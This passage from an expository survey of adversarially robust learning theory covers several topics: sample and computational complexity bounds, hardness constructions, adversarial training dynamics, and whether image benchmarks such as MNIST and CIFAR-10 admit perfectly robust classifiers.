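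- On the data that h₁ labels, the best classifier in H can be wrong both where it was already wrong and where h₁ is wrong, so its robust error is at most 2R\* + α/3.
- The robust learner adds α/3, and switching back to the true labels adds another R\* + α/3.

Attias and colleagues state that reaching R\* + α requires on the order of RS_U/α² labels, even for a learner that knows the input distribution. Their proof sketch varies how often each input occurs, which such a learner could see without labels. But labels can be necessary even when the frequencies are fixed, as in this example using the touching pairs. In every pair, a is twice as common as b, and b has the label −1. In a random three quarters of the pairs, a has the label +1, and in the rest it has −1.

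| Classifier | Robust error where a is +1 | Robust error where a is −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in H | 1/3 | 2/3 | 41.7% |
| +1 on both perturbation sets | 1/3 | 1 | 50% |
| −1 on both perturbation sets | 2/3 | 0 | 50% |

The best classifier in H chooses the label of the shared point separately for each pair. A learner that has seen no label of *a* in a pair cannot do better than 50% on that pair on average, however many unlabelled inputs it has. To get within four percentage points of R\*, it must see labels from at least about a sixth of the pairs. The number of labels needed therefore grows in proportion to RS_U, while VC_U stays at zero. This argument does not reproduce the factor 1/α².

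The paper also states that with only about VC_U labels, no learner can guarantee a multiple of R\* below 3/2. Its proof sketch again uses touching pairs, with a and b equally common. If both have the same label, the right choice at the shared point gives a robust error of 50% and the wrong one 100%, so guessing gives 75% on average. But this calculation includes only the two labellings of a pair that H contains. An improper learner that picks one label at random for both perturbation sets has an average robust error of 50%, the same as the best classifier in H. The sketch therefore supports the factor 3/2 only for learners that use the labellings in H. The example in the table rules out factors below 6/5 for all learners.

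Attias and colleagues leave open the question of the best factor achievable with about VC_U labels. The 2026 bounds do not help answer it. The factor of 3 comes from the errors of h₁ and of the best classifier in H, and a better robust learner in the last step reduces only the number of unlabelled inputs.

They also ask whether RS_U determines how many examples fully supervised robust learning needs. The 2026 bounds settle this in some cases. Under robust realizability, the number of examples needed is at least of order RS_U/α and at most of order d/α, plus confidence terms. The answer is therefore yes whenever RS_U is close to d, as it is for the touching pairs and for the halfspaces in 10,000 dimensions. Where RS_U is far below d, as it is for the inputs that share a point, the bounds remain far apart, and the general question is still open.

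## Whether the robust classifier can be found in practice

The sample sizes above don't account for computing time. Both kinds of bagging treat a call to RERM as a single step, but one call may require a very long search. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) proved in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm can find one from relatively few examples, though it may need exponential time. Whether a faster search is possible depends on the hypothesis class and the perturbation sets.

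### Halfspaces in polynomial time

Under robust realizability, RERM is easy for halfspaces. Montasser, Goel and colleagues start from the fact that the robust solutions form a convex set: if two weight vectors label every point of every perturbation set correctly, so does any weighted average of them. Each perturbed input z imposes one linear constraint on the weights, y(w·z) > 0. There may be infinitely many such constraints, but the algorithm does not have to list them:

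1. Propose weights w.
2. For each training example, look for a point z in U(x) with y(w·z) ≤ 0. If no example has one, output w.
3. Otherwise, every robust solution satisfies the constraint for z and w does not. Discard all weights that violate it, and propose new weights from the middle of the region that is left.

The two examples used earlier were (0.5, 0.4) with label +1 and (−0.3, 0.1) with label −1, with ℓ∞ radius 0.2. The weights (1, 1) fail on the second example because the adversary can move it to (−0.1, 0.3), where w·z = 0.2. A robust solution must therefore satisfy −0.1w₁ + 0.3w₂ < 0, or w₁ > 3w₂. The weights (1, 0) satisfy this condition and are robust on both examples.

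The ellipsoid method, a standard convex optimization algorithm, carries out step 3 using on the order of k²b proposals, where k is the number of coordinates and b is the number of bits used to describe the data and the solutions. Step 2 requires an efficient way to find a violated constraint. An ℓ∞ ball requires no search, because the margin condition for halfspaces turns the whole problem into a linear program: find w and u such that −uᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every coordinate and y(w·x) ≥ 1 + ε(u₁ + … + uₖ) for every example. For MNIST, this program has only 1,568 variables.

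For other convex perturbation sets, Montasser and colleagues require a separation oracle, a procedure that either confirms that a point lies in U(x) or returns a hyperplane separating the point from U(x). They also prove a near-converse, that any efficient procedure for computing the robust loss of halfspaces yields an approximate separation oracle. Such an oracle is therefore close to necessary for computing a halfspace's robust loss, though the theorem leaves open whether a learner could succeed without computing it.

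The same method works for halfspaces over computed features, such as products of pairs of coordinates, if the learner can search the transformed perturbation sets, but this condition can fail. Although ordinary learning of degree-2 polynomial classifiers is easy, Montasser and colleagues cite a 2019 result that even weak robust learning of them under ℓ∞ perturbations is intractable under robust realizability, assuming NP ≠ RP. The adversary must now optimize a quadratic function over a cube, which is NP-hard in general.

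With random label noise, where each label flips with probability η, there is usually no w that satisfies all the constraints, and the number of robust errors is not a convex function of w. Montasser and colleagues therefore minimize a convex substitute for it, called a surrogate loss. Let s = y(w·x) with ‖w‖\* ≤ 1, so that s > ε guarantees robustness. Without noise, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − s/ε) works, since the robust halfspace has zero loss. With noise, the hinge loss discourages large margins, because it penalizes a flipped example more heavily the further the example lies from the boundary.

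The remedy is a loss that keeps falling beyond s = ε, with slope −(1 − λ)/ε below that point and −λ/ε above it. The weight λ is slightly larger than η, about 0.102 for η = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05. With these values, for an input that w already labels robustly, each unit of extra margin raises the average hinge loss by 1 but lowers the average modified loss by 0.02.

The resulting algorithm runs in time polynomial in k, 1/α, 1/ε and 1/(1 − 2η), and outputs a halfspace with robust error at most η + α. However, the detailed theorem guarantees this error only at radius ε/2, which a remark improves to (1 − c)ε for any constant c > 0. The radius is smaller than ε because the surrogate loss can be low even when margins are just below ε. For example, if ‖w‖\* = 1 and every example has s = 0.99ε, the hinge loss is only 0.01, but the robust error is 100% at radius ε and zero at radius ε/2. Under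 robust realizability, the ellipsoid method succeeds at the full radius ε.

### Building a robust learner from an ordinary one

For most classes there is no direct method for RERM, but there may be a good ordinary learner. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, show how to use one as a black box. Suppose each perturbation set has at most K points. If some classifier in H makes no robust errors on the sample, it also labels every perturbed copy of every training example correctly. An ordinary learner for the realizable setting can therefore train on any weighting of these copies. The reduction uses boosting at two levels:

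1. Give a weight to every perturbed copy of every training example.
2. Draw a limited number of copies according to these weights, and go back to the original examples they came from.
3. Run boosting with the ordinary learner on all the perturbed copies of those examples, until a majority vote is correct on every copy.
4. Give more weight to the copies on which this vote is wrong, and return to step 2. At the end, output a majority of the votes.

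Boosting takes a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of points it must fit. With two levels of boosting, the algorithm calls the ordinary learner on the order of (log n + log K)² + log(1/δ) times in total. Earlier reductions needed more than K calls and a sample that grew with K. Here the sample size does not depend on K, because each vote in step 3 depends only on which original examples the algorithm drew.

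The reduction can be slow even if it makes few calls. For the 8-bit MNIST images discussed earlier, (log K)² is about 10 million, but the algorithm as stated also maintains a weight for each of up to 51⁷⁸⁴ copies of every image, which no computer can do. Montasser and colleagues prove that some dependence on K is unavoidable, because for some adversaries, every reduction of this kind needs on the order of log K calls for some class and some ordinary learner.

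An online learner avoids this dependence. It receives examples one at a time and makes at most M mistakes on any sequence that some classifier in H labels correctly. The reduction also needs an oracle that finds a perturbation the current classifier gets wrong. Under robust realizability, some classifier in H labels every allowed perturbation of the sample correctly, so the learner can treat each perturbation the oracle finds as a new example. After at most M corrections, it makes no robust errors on the sample. This resembles adversarial training, but it is guaranteed to end. However, a finite M is a much stronger requirement than a finite VC dimension. Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1, but an opponent who keeps choosing points between the known negatives and positives can force any online learner to make mistakes forever.

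### Tasks where a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn

Gourdeau and colleagues prove that no reduction can be efficient for every class unless all of PAC learning is computationally easy. Their proof starts with a class C of functions on k bits that no efficient algorithm can learn in the ordinary sense, and an adversary that can flip up to ε bits.

1. Replace each bit of x with 2ε + 1 copies of itself, and append the label c(x). For ε = 1, the input 101 with label 1 becomes 111 000 111 1.
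2. Ordinary learning is now trivial, because a classifier can read the last bit.
3. A perfectly robust classifier also exists. It takes the majority within each block, which recovers x, and then applies c. The adversary cannot change any block's majority.
4. Suppose an efficient robust learner existed. We could encode a sample for C in this way and train the robust learner on it. To label a new x, we would encode it with a random last bit. The result differs from the true encoding in at most one bit, so the robust classifier labels it correctly with probability at least 1 − α.
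5. This would be an efficient learner for C, which contradicts the choice of C.

A learner with unlimited time can succeed with (ln |C| + ln(1/δ))/α examples, up to a constant factor, so the difficulty is not due to a lack of data. The argument applies to both the constant-in-the-ball and the exact-in-the-ball risk, because the true rule ignores the last bit and is therefore constant on every perturbation set.

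Earlier proofs relied on stronger assumptions or applied to fewer algorithms. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a task that a linear separator solves when inputs are not perturbed, but they proved robust learning hard only for statistical query algorithms, which learn from estimated averages instead of individual examples. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the hardness result to all polynomial-time algorithms. In its task, one class consists of random strings and the other of outputs from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long string that looks random to any efficient algorithm. An extra coordinate reveals the label unless an adversary changes it, so only the robust task is hard. Anyone who knows the generator's trapdoor, the factors of a large number N, can distinguish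 the two classes. The proof assumes that recognizing squares modulo N is hard without the factors (the quadratic residuosity assumption).

The paper describes the robust classifier in this task as efficient and robust to very large perturbations. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, object that it is efficient only against a constant number of flipped bits. The trapdoor recognizes only exact outputs of the generator, so the classifier has to test every string the adversary could have started from. For strings of 1,000 bits, there are about 166 million ways to flip three bits and about 3 × 10²³ ways to flip ten.

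Degwekar and colleagues use error-correcting codes to construct a classification task for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find one. They take a pseudorandom function F, which no efficient algorithm can predict without a secret key. Examples of one class are encodings of (x, F(x)), and examples of the other are encodings of (x, 1 − F(x)). Each example also includes its label as a separate bit that the code does not protect. A classifier with the key can decode the string and check the encoded bit against F(x), so it has zero robust error and robust realizability holds exactly. An efficient learner without the key cannot do better than chance once the adversary erases the label bit.

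In their other task, the learner must distinguish the codewords of a random linear code from the same codewords with every bit flipped. An efficient learner can classify unperturbed examples and even generate new ones, but it cannot classify robustly.

| Construction | Perturbation the efficient robust classifier tolerates | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Gourdeau and colleagues | ε flips among (2ε + 1)k + 1 bits | some class is hard to PAC learn |
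| Bubeck, Lee and colleagues | a constant number of flips, according to Degwekar and colleagues | quadratic residuosity |
| Degwekar and colleagues, pseudorandom function | one eighth of the bits | one-way functions exist |
| Degwekar and colleagues, linear code | on the order of √m flips among m bits | learning parity with noise is hard |

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. If they exist, some class is hard to PAC learn, so the assumption in the first row is no stronger than the one in the third.

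All these tasks are artificial, and Degwekar and colleagues argue that natural ones may be easier. They prove, conversely, that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn yields a one-way function. Because the classifier exists, the two classes stay far apart after the attack, and because it is hard to learn, no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. By a known theorem, a one-way function can be constructed from any such pair of distributions. They would be surprised if photographs of everyday objects gave rise to cryptography, and suggest that natural tasks may have efficient learning algorithms that nobody has found yet.

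This is an argument from plausibility. The converse also uses a demanding definition of hardness, in which one efficient adversary must defeat every efficient learner. A task could be hard for all known learners without meeting that definition.

### Surrogate losses

Gradient methods cannot minimize a count of robust errors, because small changes to the parameters usually leave the count unchanged, so they minimize a surrogate. For a classifier that outputs the sign of a score f(z), a typical adversarial surrogate is the expected value of the largest φ(y f(z)) over z in U(x), where φ(q) = log₂(1 + e^(−q)). Since φ(y f(z)) is at least 1 whenever the sign is wrong or the score is zero, the robust error never exceeds the surrogate.

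Under robust realizability, this bound is enough. Suppose some continuous score is robustly correct on almost every example, the perturbation sets are closed and bounded, and the class allows multiplying a score by any positive constant. Multiplying the robust score by larger and larger constants brings the surrogate risk toward zero, so the lowest possible surrogate risk is zero. Any method whose surrogate risk approaches zero also drives the robust error to zero.

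Without robust realizability, a method can approach the lowest surrogate risk and still have the worst possible robust error. For example, if the only input x has each label half of the time, a classifier that is constant on U(x) has robust error 50%, the best possible, and one that changes sign inside U(x) has robust error 100%. Because φ is convex, no score has surrogate risk below φ(0) = 1. A score that varies between −0.01 and 0.01 inside U(x) has surrogate risk of about 1.007. Shrinking the variation brings this risk arbitrarily close to 1, but the robust error stays at 100%. The same calculation works for any convex decreasing φ. If the adversary could not change x, every classifier would have error 50%, so the problem would not arise.

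### Ordinary gradient training can miss the robust network

A small surrogate risk guarantees robustness only if the surrogate loss accounts for adversarial perturbations. Many different networks can reach zero training loss on unperturbed examples, and Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that gradient training can favour non-robust ones. They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The inputs have k coordinates and length √k, and any two are nearly perpendicular.

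Earlier work showed that once gradient flow classifies the training set correctly, it converges in direction to a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the sum of the squared parameters subject to y f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one. Vardi and colleagues show that in their setting every stationary point is non-robust, regardless of the network's width.

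Small parameters and robustness can conflict. For example, let k = 10,000, and take 100 positive and 100 negative inputs, all of length 100 and perpendicular to each other.

| Network | Hidden units | Half the sum of squared parameters | ℓ2 perturbation needed to change a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per example | 200 | about 200 | 50 |
| One unit per class | 2 | 0.2 | about 7 |

In the larger network, which follows the paper's existence proof, each unit has a negative bias that keeps it inactive on every example except its own. The smaller network adds up the inputs of each class and uses the two sums as weights. Its parameters are far smaller, but its output changes sharply when an input shifts along the difference between the sums. A single shift of length just over 7 changes the predicted labels of all 100 positive examples, and the opposite shift does the same to the negative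 examples.

Vardi and colleagues prove that, if the classes are balanced, adding or subtracting a single perturbation of length at most on the order of √(k/n) makes the trained network misclassify all n training examples. When n is proportional to k, this length does not grow with k, although a robust network withstands perturbations of order √k. The theorem applies only when n is at most roughly k/3, even for perpendicular inputs, and it covers robustness only at training points. In their experiments, the same perturbation also changed almost all of the network's predicted labels on much larger training sets.

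*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions for inputs that form Gaussian clusters. The cluster centres have length √k and are nearly perpendicular, each cluster has one label, and the training set may be arbitrarily large. Trained networks have low ordinary error on new examples, but perturbations much smaller than √k make them misclassify those examples. Yet a network of the same type exists that withstands perturbations of order √k with high probability. Gaussian clusters overlap slightly, so robust realizability holds only approximately.

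The theorem's conditions are strict for wide clusters. With standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, even two clusters with perpendicular centres require about 1.4 million coordinates, whereas with standard deviation 1/√k, 10,000 coordinates allow 26 clusters. Both papers concern training without an adversary, so they explain why ordinary networks can lack robustness on well-separated data but do not show that adversarial training would fail on such data.

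### Adversarial training that never settles

Adversarial training itself can fail, even for linear classifiers. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a game in which an adversary and a learner take turns. The adversary chooses the worst ℓ∞ perturbations against the current weights, and the learner then chooses weights that minimize the hinge loss on the perturbed data plus a penalty on large weights.

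Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if its average value in each class is at most ε from zero. The adversary can push that average to zero or past it. If the learner gives such a feature a positive weight, the next round of training gives it a weight that is zero or negative, and vice versa. They prove that when there are enough non-robust features and the penalty is strong enough, these weights do not shrink to zero, so training does not converge. Yet the game has an equilibrium, from which neither player gains by deviating. The equilibrium classifier is unique and ignores non-robust features.

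In an experiment on 10,000 synthetic training examples, Balcan and colleagues found that alternating training reached perfect ordinary accuracy but zero robust accuracy. Their theorem uses data in which the one robust feature sometimes has the wrong sign, so no halfspace is perfectly robust. But the training cycle can also occur without these exceptions. For example, if every input is y·(1, 0.1, 0.1) and ε = 0.5, the halfspace with weights (1, 0, 0) has margin 1, so robust realizability holds.

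| Round | Positive input the learner trains on | New weights, up to scale | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no attack | (1, 0.1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.85 |
| 1 | (0.5, −0.4, −0.4) | (0.5, −0.4, −0.4) | 0.32 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.6, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.4, −0.4) | (0.5, −0.4, −0.4) | 0.32 |

Ordinary training happens to find a robust halfspace in round 0. The alternation then moves away from it and switches forever between two other halfspaces. Both have margins below 0.5, so their robust error is 100%.

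Balcan and colleagues also analyse a method that avoids the cycle. The worst-case loss of a linear classifier has a formula, so the learner can minimize that loss directly. They prove that the solution gives every non-robust feature zero weight. In the example, each unit of weight on the second coordinate adds 0.1 to the score but lets the adversary subtract 0.5.

The cycle depends on the learner retraining completely after each attack. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues describe it, instead makes one small update after each attack. For a linear classifier with exact worst-case attacks, these updates perform subgradient descent on a convex function and converge if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. This guarantee does not apply to deep networks, because their worst-case loss is not convex and the attacks are only approximate.

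## Whether real datasets satisfy the assumption

Guarantees that assume robust realizability apply to real images only if some classifier in the class has zero or near-zero robust error on them. The usual test measures the distances between images with different labels. In the standard datasets, these distances are well above what the usual perturbation radii require. But almost any two images in these datasets are far apart, whatever their labels, so passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems.

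### Distances between classes

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes of photographs from ImageNet. By the separation theorem, some classifier is robust on all these images at any radius below half the smallest distance.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Usual radius ε | Half the distance divided by ε |
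|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 18 |

Yang and colleagues describe the separation as 3 to 7 times the typical radius, but they compare the radius with the full distance instead of half of it. On SVHN, half the distance exceeds the radius by only a small margin. The distances from test images to differently labelled training images are slightly larger than those between training images, ranging from 0.110 on SVHN to 0.812 on MNIST. The team did not compare test images with one another.

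The result also depends on the choice of radius. MNIST passes at 0.3, another common radius, but not at 0.4. The closest two training images from different classes are less than 0.8 apart, so at radius 0.4 no classifier is perfectly robust on the whole training set. Such pairs must be rare, because the average distance from an MNIST image to its nearest neighbour of another class is 0.990.

### The images left out

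The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few images. One SVHN photograph appears twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5. Another two images, very similar to each other, are also labelled 1 and 5, and one of these labels is plainly wrong. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images to get the distance of 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, they found three photographs that each appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other very noisy images.

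With these images included, both training sets violate standard realizability, because no classifier can give one image two labels, and so they also violate robust realizability at every radius. However, a classifier that is robust on all the remaining SVHN images makes at most three errors on the full training set (0.004%). For Restricted ImageNet, it makes at most eight errors among 257,748 images (0.003%).

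Removing the closest pairs always increases the smallest distance, so the distances measured after cleaning are not an independent test of the assumption. Keeping the images and counting the errors they make unavoidable, as in the transport bounds, is more informative.

### Would the test notice a failure?

Yang and colleagues also repeated their measurements after assigning the labels at random.

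| Dataset | Distance needed (2ε) | Smallest distance, original labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

They conclude that images of different classes are further apart than images of the same class. But the table also shows that MNIST and CIFAR-10 pass the test with random labels. If the labels were random, no classifier could get more than about 10% of new images right, even without an adversary. So at these radii, the test cannot distinguish a perfectly learnable dataset from one on which no classifier can beat chance. On CIFAR-10, even the average distance to the nearest differently labelled image hardly changes, from 0.479 with the original labels to 0.476 with random ones.

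A sample can easily miss conflicts that affect the whole distribution. Suppose inputs fall into 10¹² equally likely groups, inputs in the same group are less than 2ε apart, and a coin flip decides each input's label. Every classifier then has a robust error of at least 50%. A sample of 60,000 inputs contains about 1.8 billion pairs, but each pair has only a 1 in 2 × 10¹² chance of belonging to the same group and having different labels. The sample therefore has about a 0.1% chance of containing a conflict.

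CIFAR-10 is sparse in much the same way. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured how the distance from a test image to its nearest training image shrinks as the training set grows. The rate suggests that the images behave like points in a space of about 28 dimensions, where halving the distance requires 2²⁸, or about 270 million, times as many images. They estimate that it would take at least 10³¹ images for typical nearest neighbours to be about 1 apart in the ℓ2 norm. At the ℓ2 radius they study, 36/255 or about 0.14, two images conflict only if they are within 0.28 of each other. Apart from near-duplicates, a dataset of 60,000 images should contain almost no pairs that close, whatever their labels.

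Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect robustness on the underlying distribution. But they argue that if images of different classes do come close together, they do so too rarely to appear in the test sets, so high robust accuracy on those sets should be possible.

This reply is sound for the test sets, which are fixed collections of images, but the evidence supports a narrower claim about new images. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is within 2ε of a differently labelled training image, so we can be 95% confident that the same is true of at least 99.97% of new images. But this figure covers only conflicts with the 50,000 training images, while robust realizability concerns conflicts with every image that could occur.

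### Transport bounds on benchmarks

The transport formula gives the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve on a given sample, so it can measure how badly the assumption fails. Bhagoji and colleagues applied it to 2,000 training images from each of two classes by finding the largest matching among the conflicting pairs.

For the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, the lowest robust error was zero at almost every ℓ∞ radius below 0.5. Results were similar for two classes of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. For two classes of CIFAR-10, the lowest robust error was zero up to a radius of 0.2, more than six times the usual radius. These radii exceed the limits from the distance table because a conflict is less likely among 4,000 images from two classes than in a full training set.

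With more than two classes, a matching no longer gives the exact answer. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, replace it with a linear program. They allow the classifier to choose its output at random. Let qᵢ be the probability that it gives example i the correct label at the worst point of the perturbation set, and let pᵢ be the weight of that example. The program maximizes

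p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ

subject to one condition: if several examples with different labels have perturbation sets that share a point, their qᵢ add up to at most 1. The lowest robust error is 1 minus this maximum.

Suppose three equally likely examples with different labels form a triangle with equal sides, and the adversary uses ℓ2 balls.

| Side of the triangle | Shared points | Lowest error with random outputs | Lowest error without |
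|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9ε | each pair of balls shares points, but all three do not | 50% | 67% |
| 1.7ε | all three balls share a point | 67% | 67% |

In the first case, a classifier can guess at random between the two possible labels wherever two balls overlap, so it is right half the time on every example. In the second case, it has to divide its guesses among three labels at the shared point.

The full program is too large for ten classes, because the number of overlapping groups grows very quickly. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, the calculation took about three minutes with pairs alone and almost three hours with groups of three, and it did not finish within a day with groups of four. Leaving out the larger groups can only lower the result, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The loss is negligible at small radii. At ε = 3, including 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four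 did not change the CIFAR-10 bound. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, by García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), also finds that larger groups can be dropped without harm. Pairs are always enough to test robust realizability, because the lowest robust error on a sample is zero exactly when no pair conflicts.

Dai and colleagues computed these bounds for the full training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm. They report a bound of zero for CIFAR-10 at radii 1 and 2 and for MNIST at radii 1.52 and 2. The MNIST bound at radius 2 cannot be exactly zero, because their separate calculation for the digits 1, 4 and 7 gives 0.45% at that radius. These digits make up almost a third of MNIST, so the bound for all ten digits is at least about 0.14%. Exact robust realizability therefore fails for MNIST at radius 2, though only slightly.

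The calculation for three digits also shows how the bound depends on the number of images.

| ℓ2 radius | Test set, about 1,000 per digit | Training set, 1,000 per digit | Full training set, about 6,000 per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| 3.5 | 21.8% | 22.8% | 25.9% |

The larger sample gives the highest bound at every radius, and at radius 2 its bound is more than twice that of the smaller training sample. This is expected because the best classifier for a sample can adapt to the conflicts that happen to be in it, so the lowest error on a sample is, on average, below the lowest error on the distribution. A bound of zero may therefore become positive when more images are available.

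### Label errors and ambiguous images

Distances between images reveal few label errors. In SVHN, the wrong label was noticeable because a nearly identical image had the right one. If a mislabelled image has no close neighbours, its label doesn't conflict with that of any nearby image, and a sufficiently flexible classifier can be robust on it by learning the wrong label.

Such errors still matter for the distribution. By the earlier argument about noisy halfspaces, a dataset with 1% random label errors violates robust realizability even if all the images are far apart. The separation test would usually miss this violation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, since both datasets pass it even when every label is random.

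Ambiguous images have the same effect. If two-thirds of people see a dog in a photograph and one-third see a cat, and the label records one person's opinion, any classifier is wrong on that photograph at least a third of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that some dogs may look like cats, but that curated datasets mostly leave them out. In that case, a dataset may satisfy the assumption because its creators discarded difficult images, which would not help a system that has to classify every photograph it receives. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that focusing on curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

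Prach and Lampert take human vision as proof that highly accurate robust classifiers exist. People supply the labels for these datasets, and small perturbations do not affect their judgement. This is a good argument that the lowest robust error is small at small radii. It does not show that the error is zero, because people sometimes disagree or make mistakes. The argument also fails at radii where perturbations change what people see, as with the altered MNIST digits at ℓ∞ radius 0.3.

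### What trained classifiers achieve

The certified robust error of a network is the fraction of test images for which no proof rules out a successful attack. Apart from sampling error, the lowest robust error in any class that contains the network is at most this fraction. Together with the conflict bounds, this gives a range for the lowest robust error in the class.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Lower limit from conflicts | Upper limit from the best certified network |
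|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| MNIST | 2 | about 0.14% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0% | 80% |

The upper limit in the third row comes from a 2024 network that Prach and Lampert describe as the best of its kind, with a certified robust accuracy of 78.1%. The other upper limits come from a leaderboard that Dai and colleagues consulted in 2023. The ranges are wide, so the assumption could be nearly true or far from true of these datasets.

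The certified networks do much worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, even though the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated. Dai and colleagues found that the average ℓ2 distance to the nearest image of another class is between 4.3 and 7.1 for the MNIST digits and between 8.2 and 10.9 for the CIFAR-10 classes.

The ℓ∞ experiments by Yang and colleagues show the same mismatch. The accuracies below are their highest on test images under a gradient-based attack. A stronger attack reduced the accuracy to 50% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on SVHN.

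| Dataset | Half the class distance divided by ε | Best test accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.7 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 | 52% |
| SVHN | 1.5 | 63% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 18 | 82% |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have almost the same ratio, yet their accuracies differ by 47 percentage points. SVHN has less than half CIFAR-10's ratio but higher accuracy. If conflicts between images caused the errors, we would expect the best-separated datasets to have the highest accuracy.

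The networks do far better on their training images than on test images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 93% accuracy under attack on the training images and 44% on the test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed this difference. With TRADES, a method that penalizes changes in the output when the input changes slightly, dropout reduced the difference from 43 to 26 percentage points and raised test accuracy under attack from 49% to 52%.

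At larger radii, fitting even the training images can be difficult. Dai and colleagues used TRADES on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of planes, birds and ships. At a radius where the lowest possible robust error was close to zero, the training error stayed near 60%, not much better than the 67% from guessing. Larger networks helped only at the smallest radius they tried. Removing the images that even the best classifier gets wrong did not help. At ε = 3, the training error was 64% when these images were left out of training and 57% when they were included.

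Prach and Lampert nevertheless fit the training images of all ten CIFAR-10 classes robustly. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs change by no more than the distance the input moves in the ℓ2 norm. If the score of the correct class exceeds every other score by more than √2ε, no perturbation of length ε can change the prediction. After 3,000 passes through the data without random cropping or flipping, one such network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at radius 1. Its test accuracy was much lower at every radius. This suggests that network size is not the main obstacle at these radii, though Prach and Lampert note that much larger training sets might require larger networks.

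### Missing data or missing classifiers

If a robust classifier exists for CIFAR-10, the training set may be too small to identify it. Prach and Lampert prove that this can happen even when ordinary learning is trivial. Their construction resembles Nakkiran's second one, in which the label is a function of random bits and is also revealed by an extra coordinate that the adversary can erase. Prach and Lampert make the function hard to learn from a limited sample, rather than hard to compute as Nakkiran does.

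For 50,000 training examples, each input has 23 coordinates, 22 of them random signs. The sample covers at most 50,000 of the 4.2 million sign patterns, or 1.2%. If the function is random, a learner can only guess on the other patterns once the adversary erases the extra coordinate, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

Every distribution in this construction is robustly realizable for the class of all functions of the rounded signs. The result is consistent with the bagging guarantees, because that class has a VC dimension of about 4.2 million.

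Prach and Lampert also prove that robust learning is always possible with enough data when inputs are bounded. If some classifier is robust at ℓ∞ radius r and the inputs have k coordinates between 0 and 1, a nearest-neighbour classifier achieves 99% robust accuracy at radius r/2 with 37⌈1/r⌉ᵏ examples, where ⌈1/r⌉ is 1/r rounded up. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 coordinates and r just below 0.106, that is 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images, too many for the guarantee to be of practical use.

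To test whether the amount of training data limits robust accuracy on real images, one study trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making proportionally more passes over the smaller subsets to keep total computation constant. Each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy at radius 0.14 by about five percentage points. More computation on the same images helped much less. Certified accuracy also rose with the amount of data on MNIST and on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

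With all 50,000 training images, the certified accuracy was about 62%. If it kept rising five points with each doubling of the training set, it would reach 100% at roughly ten million images, but the curve has to flatten before then, as it does on MNIST. The 2024 network that reached 78.1% used a million extra images from a generative model. These are an imperfect substitute for new photographs, partly because selecting them relied on another model, trained on 940 million images.

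Another experiment suggests why robust learning needs more data. Prach and Lampert split the CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are directions in image space ordered by how much the images vary along them.

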